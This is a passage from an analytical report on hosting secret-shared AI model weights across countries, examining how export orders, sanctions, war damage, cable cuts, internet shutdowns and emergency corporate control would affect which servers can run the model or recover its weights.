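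The 2016 explanation is the closest thing to official guidance, but its discussion of encryption covers keys, passwords and cloud services, not secret shares. A developer would want a written opinion from BIS before relying on the exemption. Even an opinion might not be enough, because Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic while the three opinions on remote access were still on the BIS website.

### Who can run the model without the home server

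Suppose a developer keeps one server in its home state and the rest abroad, then receives an order like the one of 12 June. It can switch off its own server within minutes. What happens next depends on how many shares the foreign hosts hold.

| Arrangement, with one server at home | Shares abroad | Can the foreign hosts run the model? | Can they recover the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, three servers | 2, with k = 3 | No | No |
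| Replicated, three servers, as in PUMA | 2, with k = 2 | Only after switching to another protocol | Yes |
| Shamir, five servers, classical multiplication | 4, with k = 3 | Only after switching to another protocol | Yes |
| Fantastic Four, four servers | 3, with k = 2 | Yes, more slowly | Yes |

A home state loses almost nothing by allowing the additive arrangement, because it can halt the service whenever it wants and the foreign hosts cannot rebuild the weights even if they all work together. Under Fantastic Four, the home state could not halt the service or stop two foreign hosts from rebuilding the weights together.

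In the replicated and Shamir arrangements, a home state could overestimate its control. Switching off the home server halts the model, so the state appears to have a veto, but the foreign hosts already hold k shares and can get around the halt by changing protocol or pooling their shares. A careful licensing officer would therefore compare the number of shares abroad with the privacy threshold t and pay little attention to the operating quorum m.

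No protocol can let foreign hosts run the model without outside help while denying them the weights, because m can never be smaller than k. If a home state allows an arrangement that would survive its own order, it is in effect exporting the complete weights to a group of foreign companies, on the understanding that they will not combine their shares.

### What a home state would license

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. It required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for low-risk countries and approved users who took security measures, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS does not enforce it. A developer might therefore be free to send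 shares to a friendly country now, but need a licence at short notice if the government sends it a letter.

The exemption of 26 June gives a better idea of current practice. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce evaluated what it called "diversion risks", then listed the permitted organisations by name in an annex. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. If Commerce licensed the export of weight shares, it would probably also name the hosts, examine their owners and forbid transfers to anyone else. It would have good reason to insist that a share the model cannot run without stay in the United States.

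Foreign governments would have good reason to refuse that condition. After the June order, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) concluded in *Sovereign by necessity* that a state that produces frontier models can withdraw access to them within days, without notice and regardless of alliances. A country that hosted a share to escape this dependence would gain nothing if the model stopped whenever the home server did. It would want the foreign hosts to be able to keep running the model without the home server, which is the arrangement the home state is least likely to license.

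### Shares already abroad

American export rules still apply after an item leaves the United States. Moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. A standard condition of BIS licences forbids both without further authorisation. If a share counts as a controlled item, moving it from a Dutch server to a Brazilian one would need American permission, and so would selling the Dutch server to another Dutch company.

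The June letter covered reexports and in-country transfers of the two models, and Commerce treated access as a transfer. On that reading, a Dutch host would need an American licence even to answer a Dutch customer's question. A host with American customers or suppliers would probably comply. A host whose own government had ordered it to keep running the model would have to break either American law or its own country's law.

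Seizure by the host state would also change who uses the share, so American law could treat it as an unlicensed transfer. The officials who seized the server would be very unlikely to apply for a licence. Export law can discourage companies from passing shares on, but the developer has to rely on the threshold for protection against a government that has decided to take one.

### The law at the end of 2026

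Congress may settle whether remote access counts as an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items, which would give an order like the June one a stronger legal basis. China proposed controls on AI exports in October, so a Chinese developer would also have to check China's rules before sending shares abroad.

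A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop such companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. The rule affects where a developer can find hosts, though it does not decide whether a weight share is an export. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies that have American headquarters or an American parent.

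A Japanese company that wanted to host a share of the weights in Brazil could therefore need a licence for its chips, while an American company hosting there might only have to file reports. Developers who choose hosts for the least paperwork will tend to use American-owned servers in several countries, and the US government can give orders to all of their owners.

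## Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy under European sanctions

The US government could give Anthropic orders because Anthropic is an American company. Sanctions can also stop a service when neither the provider nor the customer is based in the jurisdiction that imposes them. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, cut off the Indian company Nayara Energy because of European sanctions, apparently without an order from anyone in Europe.

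### A week without email

Nayara Energy runs a refinery on India's west coast and owns about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global (2025). Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, holds 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara to its asset-freeze list as part of new sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Anyone bound by EU law must freeze a listed company's assets and may not supply it with money or other "economic resources".

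Microsoft then cut off Nayara's Outlook email and Teams messaging. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* dates this to a Tuesday, apparently 22 July. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives the following Monday, but Nayara was already in court that day. Nayara moved its staff to Rediff, an Indian email provider, but Rediff could not retrieve their old messages from Microsoft's cloud. The refinery also cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

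On 28 July, Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft's Indian subsidiary resume the service. The judge, Kaurav, called Microsoft to a hearing on 30 July but did not order it to resume the service (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). Microsoft restored the service before the hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition, with permission to return to court if the problem came back (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The judge never decided whether the suspension was lawful, although the title of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) suggests that Nayara won in court.

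### Whether the law required the suspension

Nayara argued that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service (Tripathi, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs*). The Indian government says it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. In its public statement, Microsoft gave no legal reason for the suspension, saying only that it had restored the service and was discussing "service continuity" with the EU.

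There is a reasonable case that EU law did apply. The regulation defines economic resources as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services, and the European Commission's guidance says that services can count as economic resources. The rules bind EU nationals, companies incorporated in the EU, and any other company for business it does wholly or partly in the EU. Microsoft has subsidiaries and staff in Europe, and any that helped keep Nayara's email running may have been breaking the law.

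Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, found no public evidence that the EU told Microsoft to cut or restore the service. He argues that a multinational with shared code and European support staff may find it simplest to suspend a listed customer everywhere, then look for a lawful way to resume. Adobe similarly announced in 2019 that it would withdraw its software from Venezuela to comply with an American executive order, then obtained a licence within weeks and restored the service.

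Microsoft may have over-complied, meaning that it stopped more than the law required. It resumed the service without any published licence from the EU, which suggests the suspension was unnecessary, but it could also have received private clearance or arranged for staff outside Europe to do the work. Its incentives favoured caution, because continuing unlawfully could lead to prosecution, while suspending needlessly would at worst lead to a lawsuit from one customer.

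### Why SAP held out for longer

The German software company SAP also cut off Nayara. On 24 July it withdrew updates, licence keys and access to its experts. This time Nayara's request for urgent relief failed. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, Bansal (2025) held on 23 September that SAP's Indian subsidiary should first have a chance to reply.

Nayara had signed its contract with that subsidiary, under Indian law, for services in India. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP* reports that SAP India said it could not provide the services without its German parent, and that its officials would end up in a German jail if it tried. SAP India also cited a rule that EU companies must make their "best efforts" to ensure that foreign subsidiaries do not undermine the sanctions.

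A year later, on 21 September 2026, another judge of the same court ordered SAP India to restore everything to how it was before the suspension. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported that the court gave Indian law priority because the contract gave it priority, and that the court treated SAP India as separate from its parent. By then Nayara had gone almost 14 months without support.

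Microsoft resumed service to Nayara within about a week and SAP did not, probably because SAP faced more legal risk under European law. The United States had no sanctions of its own on Nayara that would have required Microsoft to suspend service, while Germany could prosecute SAP's managers.

### The International Criminal Court and Amsterdam Trade Bank

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. heise's *Criminal Court* relays an Associated Press report from that May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, but a denial about the court as a whole doesn't settle what happened to Khan's account. According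 to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, Microsoft's position was that the court itself had moved his email to Proton. Khan clearly stopped using the Microsoft account, but the two sides disagree about who caused that.

By the end of the year the US had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials, though not the court itself. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* says companies that serve a sanctioned person risk a $1 million fine, and their staff risk up to 20 years in prison. American technology companies have kept working with the court, but uncertainty about the rules slowed the prosecutor's office for months. Court staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop providing its services. On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a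 company owned by the German government. It still depends on other Microsoft products.

Amsterdam Trade Bank fared much worse. It was a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, Alfa Bank, which the US and Britain sanctioned in 2022. The EU had not directly sanctioned the Dutch bank, but Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers indicated that they could no longer support it, as Christakis recounts. It went bankrupt in April 2022 while still solvent. Having accounts with German, Dutch and Swiss banks did not protect it.

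### Which sanctioned party stops a server

A service that runs on weight shares depends on several companies, and a government could sanction any of them. The table assumes that hosts comply with the sanctions that bind them.

| Sanctioned party | What the others must stop doing | Effect on the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Answering that customer's prompts | All keep running for everyone else. |
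| Developer | Using its share, paying it, or supplying it with services | Every complying host drops out at once. |
| Host operator | Paying it and cooperating with it | All the servers that it runs may drop out at once. |
| Chip maintainer | Buying repairs and updates from it | Each runs until something breaks or a software key expires. |
| Network carrier | Paying it for connections | Those without another carrier drop out when the line closes. |

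SAP's withdrawal is like a host losing the company that maintains its chips, because Nayara lost support for software it had already installed. Bloomberg Law's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) reported that Nayara's operations and sales were recovering after two months, thanks to government help and workarounds. A host in that position has time to find another supplier, unlike one that loses its only connection.

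Sanctions on a customer can cut it off from the model even though every server keeps running. Under additive sharing, one host's refusal is enough, so the customer must be acceptable to every government with power over any host. With five servers and a quorum of three, three hosts would have to refuse. Such a group with only two European hosts could therefore have kept serving Nayara, if the software could exclude those two for a single customer.

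Hosts see only shares of a prompt, so they may not know whose it is, but they cannot safely rely on that as a defence. The EU regulation's ban on circumvention covers people who know that their actions may help someone get around the sanctions and accept that possibility. A host that cannot tell customers apart might refuse everyone, much as Anthropic cut off Americans in June 2026 because it could not check nationality.

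### What an asset freeze does to a share

If a government lists the developer, the hosts under its law are holding a sanctioned company's property. A single share is only random numbers, but it helps to earn money when the servers run the model together, so it would probably count as an intangible economic resource. A freeze prevents anyone from using such a resource to obtain funds, goods or services. The host then has four options, none of them clearly safe:

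- Running the model for paying customers uses the frozen share to earn money, so the freeze forbids it.
- Returning the share gives an economic resource to a listed company, which the regulation also forbids.
- Refreshing the share earns nothing and gives nothing back. But it keeps the developer's asset in working order, and a regulator could call that a service to the developer.
- Deleting the share destroys property that still belongs to the developer, who could sue once the freeze ends.

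The developer keeps its ownership, but that ownership may not be worth much. An English appeal court similarly found that sanctions do not cancel creditors' rights, but lawyers warn that those rights are worth far less in practice, according to Law360's *VTB Ruling Limits Reach Of Sanctions Over Creditor Rights*.

A cautious host would switch the server off, leave the share on its disk and ask the authorities for instructions. The service would lose a server, and someone could still copy the share from the disk. If the other hosts refresh their shares without the frozen host, its share may no longer work with theirs when the freeze ends. Under additive sharing with no backup, nobody can recover the weights until the host is allowed to release its share, which could take years.

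### Three countries, one operator

Suppose a European company runs three servers, in Brazil, India and Japan, through a local subsidiary in each country. If the EU puts the developer on its sanctions list, the parent has to stop its staff from helping the developer and make its best efforts to get the subsidiaries to comply. Each subsidiary could truthfully tell a local court what SAP India told the Delhi court, that it can't provide the service without its parent. All three servers would stop, although none of the host states had imposed sanctions.

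No operator should run more than n − m servers if the model is to survive the loss of any one operator, or more than t if the weights are to stay secret from each of them. With five Shamir servers, prepared triples and t = 2, both limits are two. If every multiplication needs all five servers, n − m is zero and any operator can halt the model, however the developer distributes the servers.

Separate companies may depend on the same market, so counting operators is still not enough. In 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions, and the EU publicly regretted the decision. Five unrelated hosts could likewise all comply with American sanctions if they all need American customers, dollar payments or American chips. For each government, a developer should estimate how many hosts would obey its sanctions,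 and try to keep that number at n − m or below. This may be impossible for American sanctions, because so many data centres depend on American chips and software.

### Licences, injunctions and continuity contracts

Only the sanctioning government can license what its sanctions forbid. Adobe's licence took weeks, and a government that deliberately targeted the developer would have little reason to grant one. A developer could more realistically ask for a narrow licence that lets hosts refresh their shares or keep them safe without running the model. Such a licence would not restore the service, but it would limit the damage from a long freeze.

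Court injunctions work best when the provider already wants to resume service. Microsoft restored Nayara's email two days after the judge called a hearing, though its talks with the EU may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. Nayara needed a year in court to get an order against SAP, and that order binds an Indian subsidiary that said its support came from Germany. The court stressed that Nayara meets around 8% of India's energy needs and that the war with Iran had caused an oil crisis. An AI service might not seem as essential to a judge. An injunction can also restore only the servers whose operators the court can compel, so a group of servers spread over three countries might need three injunctions.

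On 18 November 2025, SAP and Microsoft signed a continuity contract, which arranges in advance for another company to take over a service. It covers government clients of Delos Cloud, an SAP service that stores data locally. Bloomberg Law's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running in emergencies, including foreign sanctions. The agreement is useful to a German ministry that worries about American sanctions, but a customer under EU sanctions could not count on SAP, which had cut off Nayara four months before signing the contract.

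For weight shares, a similar contract would name a standby operator for each server, preferably a local company with little business in the states most likely to impose sanctions. The standby operator would need the passwords, the software and a source of random material that did not depend on the original operator. Christakis notes that even isolated national systems tend to rely on foreign updates and security certificates, so the standby operator should rehearse running without them. The contract also weakens secrecy, because whoever can take over a server can copy its share. The limit of t servers therefore applies to standby operators too, and the developer would need several of them.

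## The 2026 Gulf war: struck data centres and lost connections

Sanctions leave a host's machines intact, so the host can rejoin once the law allows it, but a war can destroy the machines or cut them off for months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that have American bases. By 2 March, drones had damaged three data centres in two countries, all run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

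### Three damaged data centres

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate sites meant to back each other up, and its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that a strike on one zone on 1 March started a fire, and that the fire department shut off the power, including the generators. A day later AWS confirmed that drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly and that a strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged it. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) quotes the company's status page, which listed two of the three UAE zones as significantly impaired. The third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

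Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. AWS would not confirm whether its buildings had been directly damaged that time, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline.

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the repair time. It first expected to reconnect the burning UAE zone within several hours, then in "at least a day". On 30 April it expected the work in both countries to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update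 on Bahrain in early 2027.

Most customers had already moved to other regions by then, using backups or whatever data they could still reach. A weight share stored only in Bahrain would have been permanently lost. Under additive sharing, the model would have been lost too unless the developer had kept a copy of the weights. With five Shamir shares and k = 3, the other four hosts could still have recovered the weights.

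### Why the backups failed together

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that availability zones protect customers against local accidents such as a fire or a power cut. An electrical fault in one building does not make a fault in the next one more likely. If two zones fail independently, each on one day in a thousand, they fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But an attacker may well hit several of a cloud company's buildings on the same day. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

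Putting the backup in another country would not necessarily have helped. The UAE and Bahrain have separate governments and laws, so an order to a host in one would not bind a host in the other. But both have American bases, and both lost data centres within about two days. A group of five servers with one in each of these two countries would have dropped to three. If the model needed at least three servers to run, it could have continued, but losing one more would have stopped it. A developer should ask how many hosts the same war could hit, as well as how many would obey the same sanctions.

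AWS advised customers to restore their systems in other regions, ideally in Europe. As Christian points out, government agencies, banks and hospitals that were legally required to keep their data in the country could not do this, and had to wait for repairs. A host state that forbids its share of the weights to leave the country would put the developer in the same position.

### Cables in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea

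A server can also drop out when its connection fails, even if the building is undamaged. Most international data travels through cables on the seabed. The International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) reports that five active cable segments pass through the Strait of Hormuz and carry less than 1% of international bandwidth. Damage there would mainly affect the Gulf states.

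According to Cochrane's *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (2026), the war had not damaged any internet cables in the Strait of Hormuz by 26 May, although Iran had threatened to interfere with them. The threats continued after the fighting paused. In October, The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Iran planned both to attack the cables if war resumed and to delay their repair. In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels that had slowed down, circled and switched off their tracking systems near important cables. Three of them were tankers under American sanctions.

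The cables in the strait are easy to damage together. Their owners laid all of them close to each other in Omani waters because of long-standing problems with Iran (Mauldin, 2026, *Navigating Hostile Waters*). The stations where cables come ashore are even more vulnerable, cable consultant Mike Constable told Scientific American (*Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*). Drones can reach the stations, and Iran could attack them without cutting the cables it uses itself.

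Some Gulf locations have better alternatives to cables through the strait than others. Most of the UAE's cables come ashore at Fujairah, outside the strait, and most Saudi cables come ashore on the Red Sea. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have overland connections through Saudi Arabia, but Mauldin warns that these may not have room for all the diverted traffic. Secret-shared inference moves so much data that a crowded backup line might make a server too slow to use, even if the line were adequate for email.

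Undersea cable repairs take much longer in a conflict. After two cables broke in the Baltic Sea in November 2024, ships repaired both within two weeks, according to the International Cable Protection Committee. In the Red Sea earlier that year, a ship damaged by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, dragged its anchor across three cables, and the repairs took six months. Four more Red Sea cables failed in September 2025. Three were out of service for five months, and the fourth was still out in March 2026.

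A repair ship has to stay in one place for days, which makes it an easy target, and permission to enter a country's waters can take a month or more. In March, the Gulf's repair company had only one of its five ships inside the Gulf. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* adds that mines and unexploded debris would hinder repairs even after a war ended.

Hosts near a conflict could therefore be missing for half a year. If the remaining hosts rely on triples they prepared while everyone was connected, they need a six-month stock or a dealer who can supply more.

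### Iran's shutdown

Governments can also disconnect their own countries, as Iran did twice in early 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted about 20 days. The second began on 28 February at about 10:30 a.m. local time, as the air strikes escalated. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that traffic leaving the country fell to well under 1% of its earlier level. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that about 3% of Iranian addresses responded to test messages sent by Georgia Tech researchers during the same shutdown.

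Access began to return on 26 May, after 88 days. Traffic was back to 40% of its earlier level the next day, later reached 90%, and then settled at about 59%, according to Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026). It had been at roughly that level in February, between the two shutdowns.

OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported two measures of the recovery in late May. The monitoring group NetBlocks, which measures whether devices can connect, put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level. The network analysts at Kentik, who measure how much data devices move, put traffic at about 40%. Secret-shared inference needs both connectivity and data transfer, so a host might answer test messages for weeks before it could usefully rejoin.

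Iran kept most of its addresses in the routing tables, the lists that networks use to decide where to send data, but filtered the traffic and let approved users through. On 14 April it introduced "Internet Pro", which gave selected businesses and officials unfiltered access while everyone else stayed on a restricted national network. A host state with such a system could connect or block the model's server whenever it chose. During a block, its officials could still reach the server over the national network or in person, while the other hosts could not check on it.

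Peacetime shutdowns are usually shorter but can be frequent. Sudan cut off its internet ten times between 13 and 23 April 2026, for about three and a half hours each time, to stop students from cheating in exams. If a model needs every server to run, having just one in Khartoum could have halted it during each shutdown.

### A group split three against two

A destroyed server takes its share with it unless there is another copy. A server that has only lost its connection still has its share, which is as secret as before, and can rejoin when the connection returns. (A ruined building may fall somewhere in between. AWS said that it could not restore access to the data, which does not prove that nobody could ever read the disks.)

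In a network partition, some hosts lose contact with the rest but can still reach each other. Suppose servers A, B, C, D and E hold Shamir shares with t = 2, so any three can recover the weights. One weight is 7, and its shares are points on the curve y = 7 + 45x + 10x², keeping only remainders after dividing by 101. At x = 1 to 5, the shares are 62, 36, 30, 44 and 78. Damage to several cables then leaves A, B and C connected only to each other, and D and E connected only to each other.

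With prepared triples, m is 3, so A, B and C can keep running the model until their triples run out. D and E can neither run it nor recover the weights, and customers who can reach only those two lose the service.

With classical multiplication, m is 5, and the model stops on both sides. But A, B and C still hold enough shares to restart it another way. A multiplies its share by 3, B multiplies its share by −3, and C leaves its share alone. After taking remainders, they have 85, 94 and 30, which sum to 209, leaving a remainder of 7. These are additive shares, so the three can switch to an additive protocol if they have a source of triples. The higher quorum therefore makes the service less reliable without making the weights safer.

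### What happens if both sides change their shares

If the split lasts, each side may want to replace the hosts it has lost. Resharing moves a secret to new servers without assembling it, but it needs at least k of the old shares. A, B and C have enough shares to do this and could recruit two new hosts, but D and E do not.

Refreshing the shares, which a group might do routinely, can cause trouble even if only one side does it. Suppose A, B and C add the heights of the curve y = 20x + 30x² to their shares. The curve is zero at x = 0, so the weight stays at 7. Their new shares are 11, 95 and 57, but D and E missed the refresh and still hold 44 and 78. When the connection returns, anyone who combines A's new share with those two old ones gets 23 instead of 7. Errors like this across billions of weights would produce gibberish.

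Version numbers on the shares would prevent that mistake, but they can't restore a lost share. Suppose A, B and C erase their old shares after the refresh, as they should if theft is a concern, and a drone then destroys C. Four of the five servers survive, but A and B hold new shares and D and E hold old ones. No three matching shares remain, so the weights are lost unless someone kept a copy. D and E could cause the same problem by refreshing their shares.

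The three connected hosts must therefore choose between two risks. If they wait for D and E before refreshing, a thief who copied an old share can keep using it. If they refresh without D and E, all three of their servers must keep working until D and E return or new hosts receive shares.

Both sides of a split can reshare if k is no more than half of n. With six servers and k = 3, a split of three against three lets each side recruit three new hosts and build a complete group. Two services then run the same model on up to twelve hosts, and neither group can switch the other off. A thief needs three matching shares from either group. The developer can avoid this by setting k above half of n, as in the five-server example, because the two sides cannot both have more than half the servers. A software rule requiring a majority for changes would be weaker, because three hosts with enough shares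 could ignore it.

### Slow or severed

When no message arrives from A, D cannot tell from that alone whether A has lost its connection or is merely slow. Routing tables don't settle the question either, because most Iranian addresses stayed in them throughout the shutdown. The servers therefore use a timeout, and treat a server as lost if no message arrives from it in that time. A short timeout excludes healthy servers whenever traffic takes a longer route, while a long one stops the model for that long after each real failure.

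The choice of protocol affects secrecy as well as speed. Under SWIFT, if a server is reported as silent, another host can end up receiving the readable weights. If a ship's anchor cut a cable, one host could therefore get a complete copy of the model without any attack or government order. The private version of *Fantastic Four* avoids this.

Asynchronous protocols avoid timeouts. They assume that messages between honest servers arrive eventually, but set no limit on how long that takes. However, they tolerate fewer dishonest servers. If up to t of the n servers may be dishonest, a server cannot wait for all n answers, because the dishonest servers may never reply. It has to continue after n − t. The missing servers may all be honest but slow, in which case up to t of the answers received may be false. For the honest answers to outnumber the false ones, n − 2t must be greater than t, so t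 must be below n/3.

Perfect security, which allows no chance of error even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, requires t to be below n/4. Recovering a curve of degree t takes t + 1 correct points, plus two more points for each false one, so 3t + 1 points are needed if t are false. Since only n − t points are sure to arrive, n must be at least 4t + 1.

If messages always arrive within a known time limit, a group of five servers can withstand two cheating members. An asynchronous protocol, which assumes no such limit, needs seven servers for that, or nine for perfect security. If three shares are still enough to recover the weights (k = 3), the extra servers also create more ways to steal the model. The number of groups of three hosts that could recover the weights rises from 10 with five hosts to 35 with seven and 84 with nine.

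With five servers, an asynchronous protocol can tolerate only one server that cheats, so each server waits for four answers. If a lost connection splits the servers three against two, neither side can collect four answers, so both stop and resume from the same point when the connection returns. This keeps the two sides consistent, but a shutdown like Iran's could have made them wait 88 days.

### Other routes and spare copies

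A second cable along the same route does little good if one anchor can cut both. An overland cable, or one that comes ashore on a different coast, is a better backup. Satellites are another possibility. In 2024 NATO began funding a project to reroute internet traffic through them, but experts doubt that satellites can replace cables in the long term, according to Newswav's *As Iran war threatens undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz*.

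They certainly could not carry inference on a large model at a useful speed. The volume of data is too great, and a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres up, adds about half a second to every exchange, or more than eight minutes over 1,000 exchanges.

A satellite link could still carry short messages, which need hardly any capacity. D and E could use one to report that they were running but cut off, and to agree with the others on when to refresh. That would remove much of the guesswork about silent servers. The link would be less dependable in a deliberate shutdown, because the government could ban or seize the equipment.

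A host whose share might be destroyed needs a spare copy, and the safest place to keep it is usually in the same country. The copies are identical, so a government that seizes both learns no more than it would from one. If Bahrain's spare were in the UAE, and the UAE already hosted its own share, the UAE's government could seize two different shares. If three shares were enough to reconstruct the weights (k = 3), it would then need only one more.

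A spare copy of a share also has to be far enough from the original. In the UAE, a copy in the third AWS zone would have survived the first strikes, but in Bahrain, a copy in a second AWS zone would have been lost along with the first. A disk in another company's vault would have had a better chance. A share of a small model, like those in PUMA, fits on a portable drive.

Each spare copy of a share gives thieves another site to steal from. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of copying the share at any given site, independently of the others. With five hosts and k = 3, the thief has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of getting enough shares. If every host keeps one spare at a second site with the same risk, that chance rises more than sevenfold, to about 1 in 1,700, even though no government has gained a second, different share.

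Whenever the hosts refresh their shares, they also have to update their spare disks. An outdated spare can't be combined with the other hosts' new shares, so each host has to fetch its disk, write the new version and erase the old one. If hosts leave the old versions in place, a thief who reaches three vaults with outdated disks can recover the weights, however often the hosts have refreshed the shares on their servers.

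## Emergency control of companies: Nexperia and the American threat to Anthropic

A government that takes control of the company running a server can keep the server working and direct the staff who use it, whereas a missile strike would destroy it. Two governments have recently used or threatened to use such powers over technology companies, without seizing any hardware. In September 2025 the Netherlands put the chipmaker Nexperia under emergency supervision. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use a Korean War law to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms.

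### The Dutch order

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, and its parent is the Chinese company Wingtech. About 70% of its shipments used to come from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The government believed that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving production assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the Act as a tool for extraordinary circumstances, such as war or an imminent threat to national security. Ministers can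 use it to restrict the use or transfer of goods, forbid or require changes to a company's assets, and make a company surrender goods temporarily for inspection.

Karremans used only part of this power. For up to a year, Nexperia needed approval to move parts of its operations, dismiss executives or take other major decisions. The minister could block or reverse any decision that might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's supply of its chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Normal production could continue, and the order did not specify what Nexperia should make or who should get it. Nexperia could challenge the order in court, but this would not suspend it.

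The Enterprise Chamber, a specialist division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, intervened separately after some of Nexperia's own board members asked it to investigate how the company was run. In October the chamber suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the company's shares of stock to an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that this was not an expropriation. Yuching Holding, through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, still owns the stock but has lost its majority of the votes. It kept one share so that it could attend meetings and see shareholder information.

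Wingtech's experience with Nexperia suggests that a developer would not protect its weight shares much by buying the foreign companies that host them. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia within weeks, even though it still owned the company.

### How production stopped

China responded in early October with an export control on every Nexperia site in the country. Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, in Europe and sent them to Dongguan for finishing, so China could stop most finished chips from reaching customers. The European side could also stop them by withholding wafers, which it did in late October over a payment dispute. Honda halted a car plant in Mexico that month for lack of chips. The Enterprise Chamber later found that a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production and seriously jeopardised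 deliveries.

Nexperia's production chain worked like additive sharing, where every server has to take part. The Dutch order allowed normal production to continue, but the company still could not deliver because a second state controlled an essential step.

A trade deal between the United States and China brought the first relief. The two countries told the Dutch government, which was not a party to the deal, that China would let supplies resume. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, following talks with Chinese officials. In a government statement, he called China's measures to restore supplies "a show of goodwill".

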